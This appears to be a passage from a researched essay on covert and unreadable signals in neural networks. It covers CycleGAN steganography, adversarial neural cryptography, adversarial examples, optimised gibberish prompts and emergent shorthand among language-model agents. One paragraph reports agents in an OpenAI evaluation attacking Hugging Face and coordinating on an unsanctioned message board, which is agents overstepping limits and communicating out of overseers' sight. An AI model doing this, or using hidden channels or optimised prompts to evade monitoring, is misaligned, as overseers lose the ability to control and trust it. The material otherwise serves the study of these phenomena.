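The simplest remedy is to stop requiring the network to reconstruct the photograph. Wu and colleagues note that some researchers do this by leaving the reconstruction of the richer images out of the cycle loss. But the cycle loss can also improve the translations. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added a cycle loss to MUNIT, a related system that normally has no explicit one, and found that its translations preserved the layout of the scene better. When they lowered the weight of the loss in an ordinary CycleGAN, the translations became unreliable.

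These results fit the claim that the demand for reconstruction causes the hiding, but they don't establish it, because they concern translation quality, not how much of the photograph remains in the map. Some traces might remain without any such demand, as they did in the untrained message outputs Lowe and colleagues studied. The demand explains why CycleGAN's signal is detailed enough to reconstruct a roof.

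#### Giving the information a place

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where F could store whatever the map could not show. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) built a similar system in *Augmented CycleGAN*. It compares the original image with its translation and computes a separate code for what is missing. The second generator receives both the translation and the code, so in principle it can restore the original without relying on faint patterns.

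Wu and colleagues built StegoGAN, a version of CycleGAN for images with content that has no counterpart in the other set. Maps, for example, have place names, which don't appear in aerial photographs. An ordinary CycleGAN can turn such a map into a normal-looking photograph and then recover the correct town names from it. StegoGAN scores each internal feature by how far it lacks a counterpart and passes the high-scoring features directly to the second generator. It also adds weak noise to the translated image to destroy any signal hidden there.

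This improved the translations a good deal. The researchers trained the systems on French maps with place names and tested them on places whose reference maps had no names, so any text they produced was invented. StegoGAN got 66.1 per cent of pixels right to within two colour levels, against 15.1 per cent for CycleGAN. In a similar test with scans of healthy brains, a tumour detector flagged 1.1 pixels per 10,000 in StegoGAN's images and 21.9 in CycleGAN's. But StegoGAN combines an open store with noise, so these gains don't show that an open store alone would be enough.

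Another test by Wu and colleagues suggests that a network with an easy channel may use it for more than the information that fits nowhere else. Training normally penalises StegoGAN for using the extra store. Without the penalty, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 77 to 271 (lower is better). They explain that the network could then send everything through the store, including what the picture should have shown.

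Networks can hide information even when the visible output has plenty of room for it. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between two computer-generated actors who performed the same actions with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Each image of one actor had a single counterpart, so no information had to be hidden. The reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a version trained to withstand it. The researchers found this surprising and took it as a sign of a hidden signal, but the evidence is indirect, since a network can be sensitive to noise for other reasons.

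*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example. The team used CycleGAN to turn masks, which are outlines of cell nuclei, into artificial microscope images. Such an image can show every nucleus in the mask, but in one severe case the first generator drew only one. The second generator still rebuilt the entire mask almost perfectly from that image. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had little effect because a microscope image with missing nuclei still looks realistic.

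The argument therefore doesn't require that the visible format have no place for the information. If there is too little room, the network must hide some of the information to make an exact reconstruction possible. But it can also hide information when there is enough room, as long as the loss doesn't favor encoding it visibly.

#### Disturbing the faint patterns

If a network recovers hidden information by reading faint patterns, disturbing those patterns during training should prevent it. Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to each map before G received it, so the loss for the photograph became ||G(Fx + noise) − x||. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the fake.

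To test how much G still relied on hidden information, they replaced every colour in F's map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes faint variations but leaves the visible map almost unchanged. They then measured the rise in reconstruction error. For aerial photographs, the error rose by 21.8 with the ordinary CycleGAN, 12.3 with noise and 7.5 with the guess discriminator. For frames from a driving game, the rises were 27.4, 9.2 and 11.4, in the same order. Both methods reduced this reliance but did not end it, and the networks with the guess discriminator still tended to hide road markings.

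The translations themselves improved much less. When the networks labelled the driving-game frames by type of object, average accuracy rose from 22.6 to 24.0 per cent with noise. A network trained on matched pairs reached 40.4 per cent.

A more selective approach than adding noise is to clean the image. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a noise-removing network between the two generators in a system that turned daytime scenes into night-time ones. The system's images were better training data for other networks than an ordinary CycleGAN's. Utz and colleagues compared this method both with adding noise and with their own filter, which deletes the highest-frequency half of the image's components before the second generator receives it.

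As a practical test, they trained a separate network to find nuclei, using CycleGAN's artificial images as examples and the rebuilt masks as labels, then tried it on real microscope images. A hidden signal is harmful here because the masks then mark nuclei that the images don't show. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei found, averaged over three runs. The strict score requires a closer match between the detected outline and the real one.

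| Method (Utz and colleagues) | F1, looser match | F1, strict match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 68.6 ± 4 | 43.3 ± 4 |
| High-frequency filter | 74.0 ± 1 | 67.4 ± 1 |
| Noise-removing network | 74.7 ± 2 | 62.4 ± 7 |
| Added noise | 50.3 ± 37 | 44.5 ± 36 |

Adding noise seems to have removed the hidden signal, but it made training so unstable that the results varied enormously. The noise-removing network left some of the signal in place. Utz and colleagues saw no sign of the signal when they used the filter. On a second, less varied set of images, where they think less was hidden to begin with, the filter beat the ordinary CycleGAN by only 2 points on the looser match.

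Chu and colleagues had hoped that blocking the hidden signal might force the networks to learn more meaningful translations. The later results support a weaker claim, that filtering out the signal makes the second generator depend on what is visible in the images but does not ensure that the first generator draws the right things. With the filter, the rebuilt masks now matched the artificial images, but those images still did not match the masks that Utz and colleagues had started from.

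### A lenient warden

CycleGAN's discriminator resembles the warden in the prisoners' problem, since it penalises maps that look wrong. The resemblance can be made more exact. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe a standard from Christian Cachin, which measures the security of steganography by the relative entropy between ordinary images and images that carry messages:

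D = Σ p(ordinary) log [p(ordinary) / p(message-carrying)]

If D is zero, the two kinds of image follow the same distribution and no statistical test can tell them apart. CycleGAN's realism loss pushes D toward zero because it rewards F for producing maps that follow the distribution of real ones.

F's maps fall well short of that standard, since a common contrast tool reveals the difference. Bashkirova and colleagues suggest that the discriminator misses it because it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place, so it has to learn what maps look like in general. Its training also doesn't reward finding or reading a message. The pressure to keep the signal faint is only a side effect of training F to make realistic maps.

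### Training networks to keep secrets

Other researchers have made secrecy an explicit part of the loss. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three networks named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice receives a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key, and produces 16 numbers. Bob has to recover the message from these numbers and the key, while Eve has to recover it from the numbers alone.

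Eve's loss is the number of bits she gets wrong. Alice and Bob share a loss, which for messages of N bits is

Bob's error + (N/2 − Eve's error)² / (N/2)²

For a 16-bit message, the second term is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, as she would by guessing. It is about 0.06 when she gets 6 wrong and 1 when she gets none wrong. It is also 1 when she gets all 16 wrong, because she could then recover the message by flipping every bit.

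Training alternated between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve. In one successful run, Bob and Eve both improved at first. Around step 10,000 Eve began to do worse, and by about step 15,000 Bob could read almost everything and Eve very little. The method Alice and Bob found differed from the simple textbook ones. Changing one bit of the key typically caused large changes in three to six of the 16 numbers.

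An eavesdropper that has only trained against earlier versions of a code may be a weak test of it, so Abadi and Andersen fixed Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against them. Of 20 runs, six had already failed. In the other 14, the best new Eve in each got between 4.67 and 6.97 of the 16 bits wrong. The average was 6.1, which means about 10 bits right, compared with 8 from guessing. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if Bob made almost no errors and Eve got at least 6 bits wrong, and 10 of the 20 runs met this standard. The secrecy was modest and was tested only against networks of one design.

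The new Eves also help to distinguish a private code from a secret key. Alice and Bob develop a convention, which could include, for example, the order in which they combine the message with the key's bits. Any order would work equally well if both used the same one. A new Eve can learn this convention by training on Alice's output, but she still lacks the key. CycleGAN has no key, so someone with enough photographs and F's maps of them could presumably train a new network to read the hidden signal, as G learned to.

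The two systems also hide different things. CycleGAN's maps hide the existence of a signal from people, while Alice's output hides only the meaning of her message. Her output doesn't have to look like anything in particular, and Abadi and Andersen note that it could even contain obvious marks identifying it as encrypted. They list steganography as a subject for further work.

In a second experiment, Abadi and Andersen came closer to hiding something in an ordinary output. Alice received three related quantities and published an estimate of a fourth, along with an encrypted message for Bob. Training rewarded an accurate public estimate but penalised anything that helped Eve work out one of the three inputs. Early in training, Eve estimated that input better than a network given only its distribution. By the end, this advantage was gone, the public estimate was only slightly less accurate than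 Bob's, and Bob's was about as accurate as possible. Training had removed information about the input from a useful output, the reverse of what happened in CycleGAN.

### Hiding an identity, hiding a reference

The secret can be the sender's identity rather than a message. *Seq2Seq Mimic Games* (Leni, Levine and Quigley, 2018) adapts Alan Turing's imitation game for three networks. An interrogator receives anonymous strings of symbols from two players, blue and red, and scores by identifying who sent each string. Blue scores when the interrogator recognises it, and red scores when the interrogator mistakes it for blue. Each player has an auxiliary network that learns to predict whether the interrogator will label a string "blue", and the player adjusts its strings to raise that prediction.

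The researchers ran seven versions. When the players were identical, the interrogator could not tell them apart. When blue could send up to six symbols and red only five, blue used the difference to identify itself. When these limits were reversed, red did not use its longer strings, and the interrogator failed again. The interrogator succeeded in only one other version, where red had half as many internal units as blue and could not reliably copy blue's fixed replies.

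Red wins by hiding, which it does when its strings carry no information about who sent them. This isn't covert signalling, because red has no partner and sends nothing for anyone to decode. When blue succeeds, it signals openly in a way that red can't imitate. The rewards favoured hiding in all seven versions, but red's ability to hide depended on what each player could do.

In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games* (Yu, Mu and Goodman, 2022), a speaker has to indicate an object to a listener without revealing it to an eavesdropping adversary. The adversary's success counts against the pair, so this is covert signalling in the full sense. The pair developed a covert code if they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Shared knowledge works somewhat like Bob's key, because it gives the listener something that an eavesdropper cannot get from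 the messages.

Yu and colleagues found that the adversary also led the pair to use fewer messages, each with more meanings. This ambiguity could help against an eavesdropper, provided the listener has another way to tell which meaning applies. CycleGAN's training instead favoured maps that each fit only one photograph.

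## Patterns that networks read and people do not

A network can also respond to a pattern that no network learned to write. Photographs of dogs may differ from photographs of frogs in faint textures, and a network trained to tell the two apart will use those textures if they lower its loss. Such a pattern is a code in the sense that the mercury level in a thermometer is one. It carries information, but it has no sender and isn't a convention, because the photographs would contain it whether or not anything could read it.

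### Features that a small change can flip

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that Chu and colleagues compared with CycleGAN's maps. To make a classifier mistake a dog for a frog, an attacker starts with a photograph x of the dog and repeats the step

x ← Π[x − α∇L(x, frog)]

L(x, frog) is the loss the classifier would have if "frog" were the right answer, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, not the weights. α sets the step size, and Π shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. The finished picture still looks like a dog to people.

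Researchers had tended to see these errors as flaws in the networks, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

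E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging change δ that the limit allows:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In class +1 each number is on average 0.01 above mid-grey, and in class −1 it is 0.01 below, with independent random variation of 0.1. A single number gives the right class only 54 per cent of the time. But the sum of all 3,072 differences from mid-grey averages +30.7 in one class and −30.7 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a classifier that uses the sum is almost never wrong. Lowering every number by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels, moves the sum for an average image from +30.7 to −30.7, but a person would see the same speckled grey before and after.

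People can see some of what attacks add to images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance on most of the images. Still, non-robust features usually look like noise to people, including those that *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds in medical scans.

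### Wrong labels that teach

If non-robust features really predict the class, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, either at random or by moving every class on by one, so that dogs became "frogs" and deer became "dogs".
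3. They altered the photograph with 100 gradient steps towards the target class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The total change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) could not exceed 0.5. If spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size would shift each value by about two brightness levels. To people, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers also ran the experiment with a limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of nine groups of animals.

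| Training data (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

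A network can learn from the wrong labels because the training pictures also contain faint patterns that match those labels. With the shifted labels, every picture that looked like a dog was labelled "frog", while the pictures labelled "dog" showed deer but contained the faint pattern that the first classifier associates with dogs. An ordinary photograph of a dog has both the visible features that training linked to "frog" and the faint ones that it linked to "dog". A network that used only visible features would get every test photograph wrong, so a score of 43.7 per cent means that the new network often used the faint ones. With random labels, the visible features do not predict any particular label, so they interfere little with the faint ones.

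Whether the new network relies more on visible features or hidden patterns depends on the attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the shifted-label version with two ways of limiting the change to the photographs. With a limit on the total change, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2 per cent of test photographs and the shifted label to 27.3 per cent. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, the figures were 23.7 and 40.4 per cent, which means the network relied more on the visible features.

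### Did the first network leak its knowledge?

In the random-label experiment, a network could have learned from features that people can see, a weakness that Gabriel Goh examined in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem with a visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts every picture slightly towards its new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a network could learn from. Shifted labels rule this out, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so a network that learned from the feature would misclassify ordinary pictures. The lower figures in the table are therefore the safer evidence.

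Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected more broadly that the experiment may be a disguised form of distillation, because the wrong labels come from a trained network and so contain information about it. To show that the alterations weren't necessary, Wallace trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, and ran it on the 50,000 training photographs. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs scored 49.7 per cent on the normal test, though none of its training labels were correct.

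In a stranger version, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing. The labels make no sense to people. A dress, for example, was labelled "8". A second network, started from new random weights and trained only on the labelled clothing, recognised 91.04 per cent of real handwritten digits. As in the owl experiment, the training data look unrelated to what the second network learned. But here each label directly gave the first network's closest digit match for a picture, whereas the number lists in the owl experiment contain no answers to questions about animals.

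Engstrom and colleagues accepted the word "distillation" in one sense, arguing that features had passed from one network to another, as they had claimed all along. New networks with a different architecture also learned from the altered photographs, so training could not simply have copied the first network's weights. A green background is one such feature. A classifier that associates it with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog, and a network trained on that mistake learns that photographs of frogs often have green backgrounds.

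This answers the objection that the result is an artefact. But Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn a good deal from wrong labels without any added pattern, so the new network's success does not by itself prove that the attack inserted one. Changing the attack while keeping the labels the same gives better evidence.

### Shared patterns and model-specific patterns

Nakkiran made that change. The usual attack lowers the loss of one classifier, f, for the target class. Nakkiran added a second term for ten other classifiers, f₁ to f₁₀, which had the same design but different random starting weights:

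L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

Lowering this sum produces a picture that fools f while the other ten still see what is really there. The attack fooled f about 99 per cent of the time, as the usual one did. But when Nakkiran tried the pictures on a newly trained network that had played no part in making them, the difference was enormous:

| Limit on the change (Nakkiran) | Usual attack fools a new network | Modified attack fools a new network |
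|---|---|---|
| On each pixel value | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| On the total | 82.5% | 1.7% |

Networks also learned nothing about the correct classes from the modified pictures. Those trained on the pictures with shifted labels classified 2.5 and 2.8 per cent of normal test photographs correctly, and gave the shifted label to more than 70 per cent. They had learned to match the shifted labels to what the pictures visibly showed, for example by labelling dogs as frogs. The labels still agreed with the first classifier's answers, so training on labels that agree with a network's answers is not enough to pass on what that network has learned.

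These results separate two kinds of pattern. A shared pattern lies in the data, so networks trained separately on similar data respond to it in the same way. A model-specific pattern depends on the weights of one network, and only that network, its copies and perhaps its close relatives respond to it. Showing the pattern to a network from a separate training run tests which kind it is, much like the cross-pairing test for private codes. A model-specific pattern is as useless to unrelated networks as a private code, even though no sender and receiver trained together to produce it.

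Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they took Nakkiran's result as support, because networks did not learn from the patterns that failed to transfer. Their own data showed the same link. They trained networks of five designs on the shifted-label pictures, and the first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most.

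Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of pattern is. They trained four extra networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed, and measured how far each alteration moved the four networks' average answer. They compared this shift with the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. When the attack could change each value by about one brightness level, 64.3 per cent of successful attacks moved the average by less than a tenth of that difference. At eight levels, the share was 0.2 per cent. This suggests that weak attacks mostly find quirks of one network, while stronger ones mostly find patterns that other networks share. The quirks are fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network recovered the true class in 85.7 per cent of pictures made by Nakkiran's method, whereas ordinary adversarial examples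 kept their false label 95.1 per cent of the time. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of pattern probably lie on a continuum.

### How widely networks share them

Whether a network uses a pattern appears to depend on its training task as well as on the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features on networks that learn without labels, by matching altered versions of a picture, filling in missing patches or removing noise. They trained each kind of network on pictures that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, then compared how useful it was for classification with a network trained on natural pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the network kept 31 per cent of the accuracy achieved with natural pictures, against 79 per cent with robust features. Adversarial examples transferred easily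 between classifiers of different designs but poorly between networks with different training tasks, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts for a particular way of learning.

The findings on different designs conflict. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers show almost no similarity in what they are sensitive to, and that attacks transfer only weakly between them. The similarity was consistently positive among classifiers trained on adversarial examples to resist them.

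Faint patterns can also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary classifier with an attack-resistant one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. The ordinary classifier alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the resistant one alone on another 2,140. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 let the ordinary classifier get up to 31.8 per cent of them right. Of the photographs that caused such errors in either of two classifiers with different designs, typically less than 15 per cent caused them in both. Trimming 2 per cent off the edges removed 738 photographs from the affected group and added 873 new ones. Some of these may be borderline cases that any small change would tip, but the result shows that networks can make similar numbers of such errors on different photographs.

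Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest why useful patterns look like noise. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its activations, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1, increasing each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "frog". The attacker's pattern contains small amounts of 50 unrelated features, so nobody would recognise it as a frog. On this account, networks can learn from the mislabelled pictures because those features are useful in their own right.

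Gorton and Lewis tested the theory on small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, they had only an indirect measure of superposition and could not control it, so the theory is less certain there. The theory also makes it harder to separate the role of the data from that of the weights, since the features may come from the data while their overlaps belong to the network.

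### DALL-E 2's supposed vocabulary

In 2022, DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written captions, seemed to have a language of its own. It was bad at spelling, and text in its pictures often came out as nonsense. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, fed the nonsense back in as captions. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and copied two strings from the result. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or other pests about half the time. When they joined the bird phrase and the bug phrase with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

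Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that some strings gave random pictures, that the bird phrase sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for a particular style, and that reliable strings took a lot of experimenting to find. They did not report how many strings they tried. Because the system draws something for any caption, a long enough search will turn up strings that seem to have a meaning. The farmers' caption also didn't mention birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables, but one would also expect a mismatch if the subtitles carried no message.

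Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, found that many strings from DALL-E 2's pictures had no consistent meaning, and proposed a simpler explanation for the bird phrase. When the system splits captions into tokens, "Apoploe" shares its opening tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, so the phrase may resemble bird names in the training data. Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that the phrase was an adversarial example, which the part of the system that processes captions represents much like "bird", and the shared tokens would explain this similarity.

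If this explanation is right, it should be possible to invent such words on purpose, and Millière did. "Uccoisegeljaros", assembled from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced images of birds. Words with no borrowed pieces also worked if they looked like the right kind of word. "Vacyloraxin" relied on its resemblance to names of medicines, and "Woldenbüchel" produced German or Austrian village scenes. These results show that a made-up word can work without any secret vocabulary. They don't prove that word pieces explain "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and Millière says only that they may be part of the explanation.

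Millière also tried the words on DALL-E mini, which has a different design, training set and way of splitting words. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both systems, as intended. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. Both words come from the same European words for butterfly, which will be in many systems' training data, but each system weighs the pieces differently. So even a pattern with an obvious source in the data can work in one network and fail in another.

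### Gibberish prompts

Computers can also search for gibberish that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. The search tries many combinations of tokens and keeps those that make the desired output more likely, whether or not they form readable text. Attacks on image classifiers adjust pixels in a similar way.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that prompts optimised to produce passages from Wikipedia often included tokens such as "wiki", although the passages themselves did not. The order of the tokens was less predictable than in normal prompts but more predictable than in random strings. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) reported that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a small subset of a model's activations is enough to distinguish them from natural language. *Unnatural language processing* (2023)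 also found deep differences in how models process the two kinds of text, but did not explain why ill-formed prompts can outperform human ones.

Models can even train on text that people cannot read. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced the instructions in a small training set with unreadable equivalents, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the originals. For three models, the version trained on unreadable instructions won 49.78, 47.13 and 52.22 per cent of comparisons, close to a tie. The answers were unchanged, so the models may have learned much of what they needed from those.

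Gibberish prompts optimised on one model sometimes work on others. In *RLPrompt* (2022), prompts for changing the style of a text, optimised on one size of GPT-2, beat random prompts on every other size, but the margin depended on both the source and the target model. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested 100 prompts optimised on the open model Vicuna on other companies' models, with GPT-4 rating the responses. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half got the top rating. The search had started from text written by GPT-4, so traces of readable wording may have helped. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), however, found that optimised strings often fail on other models, even within the same family.

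A prompt that works on several separately trained models must rely on something they share, such as associations between word pieces in overlapping training text. When a prompt works on one model but fails on another, the result is harder to interpret, because the prompt may depend on the first model's exact weights or may use a shared association that the second model's later training has suppressed. Nakkiran could separate these possibilities for images by training new networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Doing the same for large language models is far more expensive, and comparing released models is no substitute because they also differ in data, size and later training.

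## Shorthand and unreadable text in language models

Computer searches produced the gibberish prompts, but language models also write text of their own that outsiders struggle to follow, sometimes without any instruction to do so. News reports have used "secret language" for at least four different things:

| What the reports describe | Who can read it | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed labels, such as "cold read" for a check by someone with no stake in the result | Anyone who has seen enough earlier uses | Repeated dealings between agents that remember them |
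| Compressed shorthand | Often other models, and people with some effort | A limit on length, or an instruction to be brief |
| Odd or illegible reasoning text | Perhaps only the model that wrote it, perhaps nobody | Training that scores the answer but not the reasoning |
| Internal vectors, or "neuralese" | A network built or trained to receive them | Engineers who connect networks directly |

### Words that a group settles on

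Researchers use the naming game to study how agents come to agree on labels. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a version in which agents meet in pairs and each outputs one of two words, guided by a memory of its most recent encounters. Both agents gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. They get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

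Suppose a match earns 100 points, a mismatch loses 50, and 60 per cent of agents currently say A. Saying A then earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points on average, while saying B earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. Agents that repeat what has worked drift towards A, which further raises the average score for saying A. The same feedback leads to one of the six codes in the three-colour game, but here it acts across a population instead of within a pair.

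In 2025, Ashery and colleagues had groups of language models play this kind of game, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and shared names emerged. Baronchelli (2026), the senior author, adds in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that a group could develop a bias that its individual members lacked. This could happen, for example, if an agent has no preference when its memory is empty but abandons one word more readily than the other after a mismatch. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, reports that a small committed minority could also tip a group into using a new name.

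In signalling games, language models with a private notebook coordinate on a code more reliably than models that see only recent rounds. The latter do worse once the vocabulary grows too large for them to track. In all these games, researchers gave the models the task of coordinating, so only the choice of words arose unprompted.

The words in such shorthand can be ordinary English. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a guessing game in which groups of ten agents had to refer to six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on the Qwen model called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds. Agents from different groups did so only 16 per cent of the time, even after the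 researchers matched up the groups' objects in whatever way gave the most agreement.

The groups must have differed in more than which objects they attached the words to. If every group had used the same six words equally consistently and differed only in that way, the best matching would have lined the words up and brought the second figure close to the first.

The comparison resembles a cross-pairing test, but the result has a different cause from the failures at Hanabi, where the agents' conventions were in their weights. Language-model agents in a game like this usually learn local meanings from the record of earlier rounds, so an outsider who reads the same record can learn them too.

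Agents also copy one another when they have no need to agree. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents that wrote on a wiki during a test. The wiki required a username, and nobody told the agents what to choose. They joined capitalised pieces into names such as Sector61ScoutJan12, and only 6 per cent of the pieces were new. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. In a fitted model, the last 30 names had a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before them had a weight of 0.19.

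A simple rule describes this fashion. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, and either copies each piece from one of the last thirty names, with probability 1 − ε, or invents a new piece, with probability ε. The same rule describes the turnover of human first names. The usernames don't quite meet Lewis's definition of a convention, because no agent gained anything from having a name like the others. So the spread of a phrase among agents is, by itself, weak evidence that it helps them coordinate.

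Better evidence of coordination comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Baronchelli notes that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, where they used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions on shared infrastructure. An outsider can read those words but would have to see what happened next to know how binding they were.

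### Messages that get shorter

A task can create pressure for brevity. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying communication between language-model agents under controlled conditions. In one scenario, an alien called a Veyru falls ill, and a stranger who can see its symptoms has to consult a doctor of Veyru medicine by phone. The Veyru deteriorates if they take too long to communicate, so when the emergency repeats, the pair benefits from any abbreviation that both understand. The team says that agents developed their own language under pressure in another scenario, a spot-the-differences game. The team also wants to know how such languages pass to new agents, which would help show whether an outsider can learn the shorthand or only the original partners can use it.

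In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested separately what models do under a tight length limit and what they do on request. One model described one of ten pictures, and another had to pick it out, so guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. They first asked for ordinary descriptions of limited length. With a one-word limit, GPT-4o made up a word for 46 per cent of flags and 64 per cent of simple geometric scenes. Some of these words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, but others, such as "blorple", are not. When allowed two words, it almost never made one up.

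Qwen invented no words, even under the one-word limit. Pixtral invented words for 75 per cent of flags, but at every message length its games succeeded about as often as guessing would, so nothing suggests that its new words conveyed information to the receiver.

Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to invent a concise language. With descriptions of about ten characters, receivers told to expect such a language identified 89 per cent of flags, against 79 per cent with ordinary descriptions. Receivers that were not told did 10 to 15 points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on the geometric scenes. Much of the flag language was probably abbreviation, since an uninformed receiver could still follow most of it.

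In another test, the researchers asked for descriptions that would be hard for outsiders to interpret. Two copies of GPT-4o that had not shared their schemes still succeeded in up to 71 per cent of games, about 30 percentage points more than the best pairs of different models. Copies of the same model apparently come up with similar schemes even before they exchange any messages.

Models can also recover the content of text that people find hard to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had models rewrite passages in a dense, irregular form called BabelTele. By their measure, it kept 99.5 per cent of the meaning in 27.9 per cent of the characters. Other models could often use the compressed text, but how well depended on which model wrote it and which read it.

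All of this shorthand came from a limit or an instruction. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested how much the instruction matters when the only channel is a row of ten numbers. Copies of GPT-4o played two-player games in which each had to choose whether to cooperate. The researchers told some agents to communicate through the numbers, without suggesting any meanings, and told others only to produce numbers. They measured how evenly the agents used the m available numbers:

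H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log m

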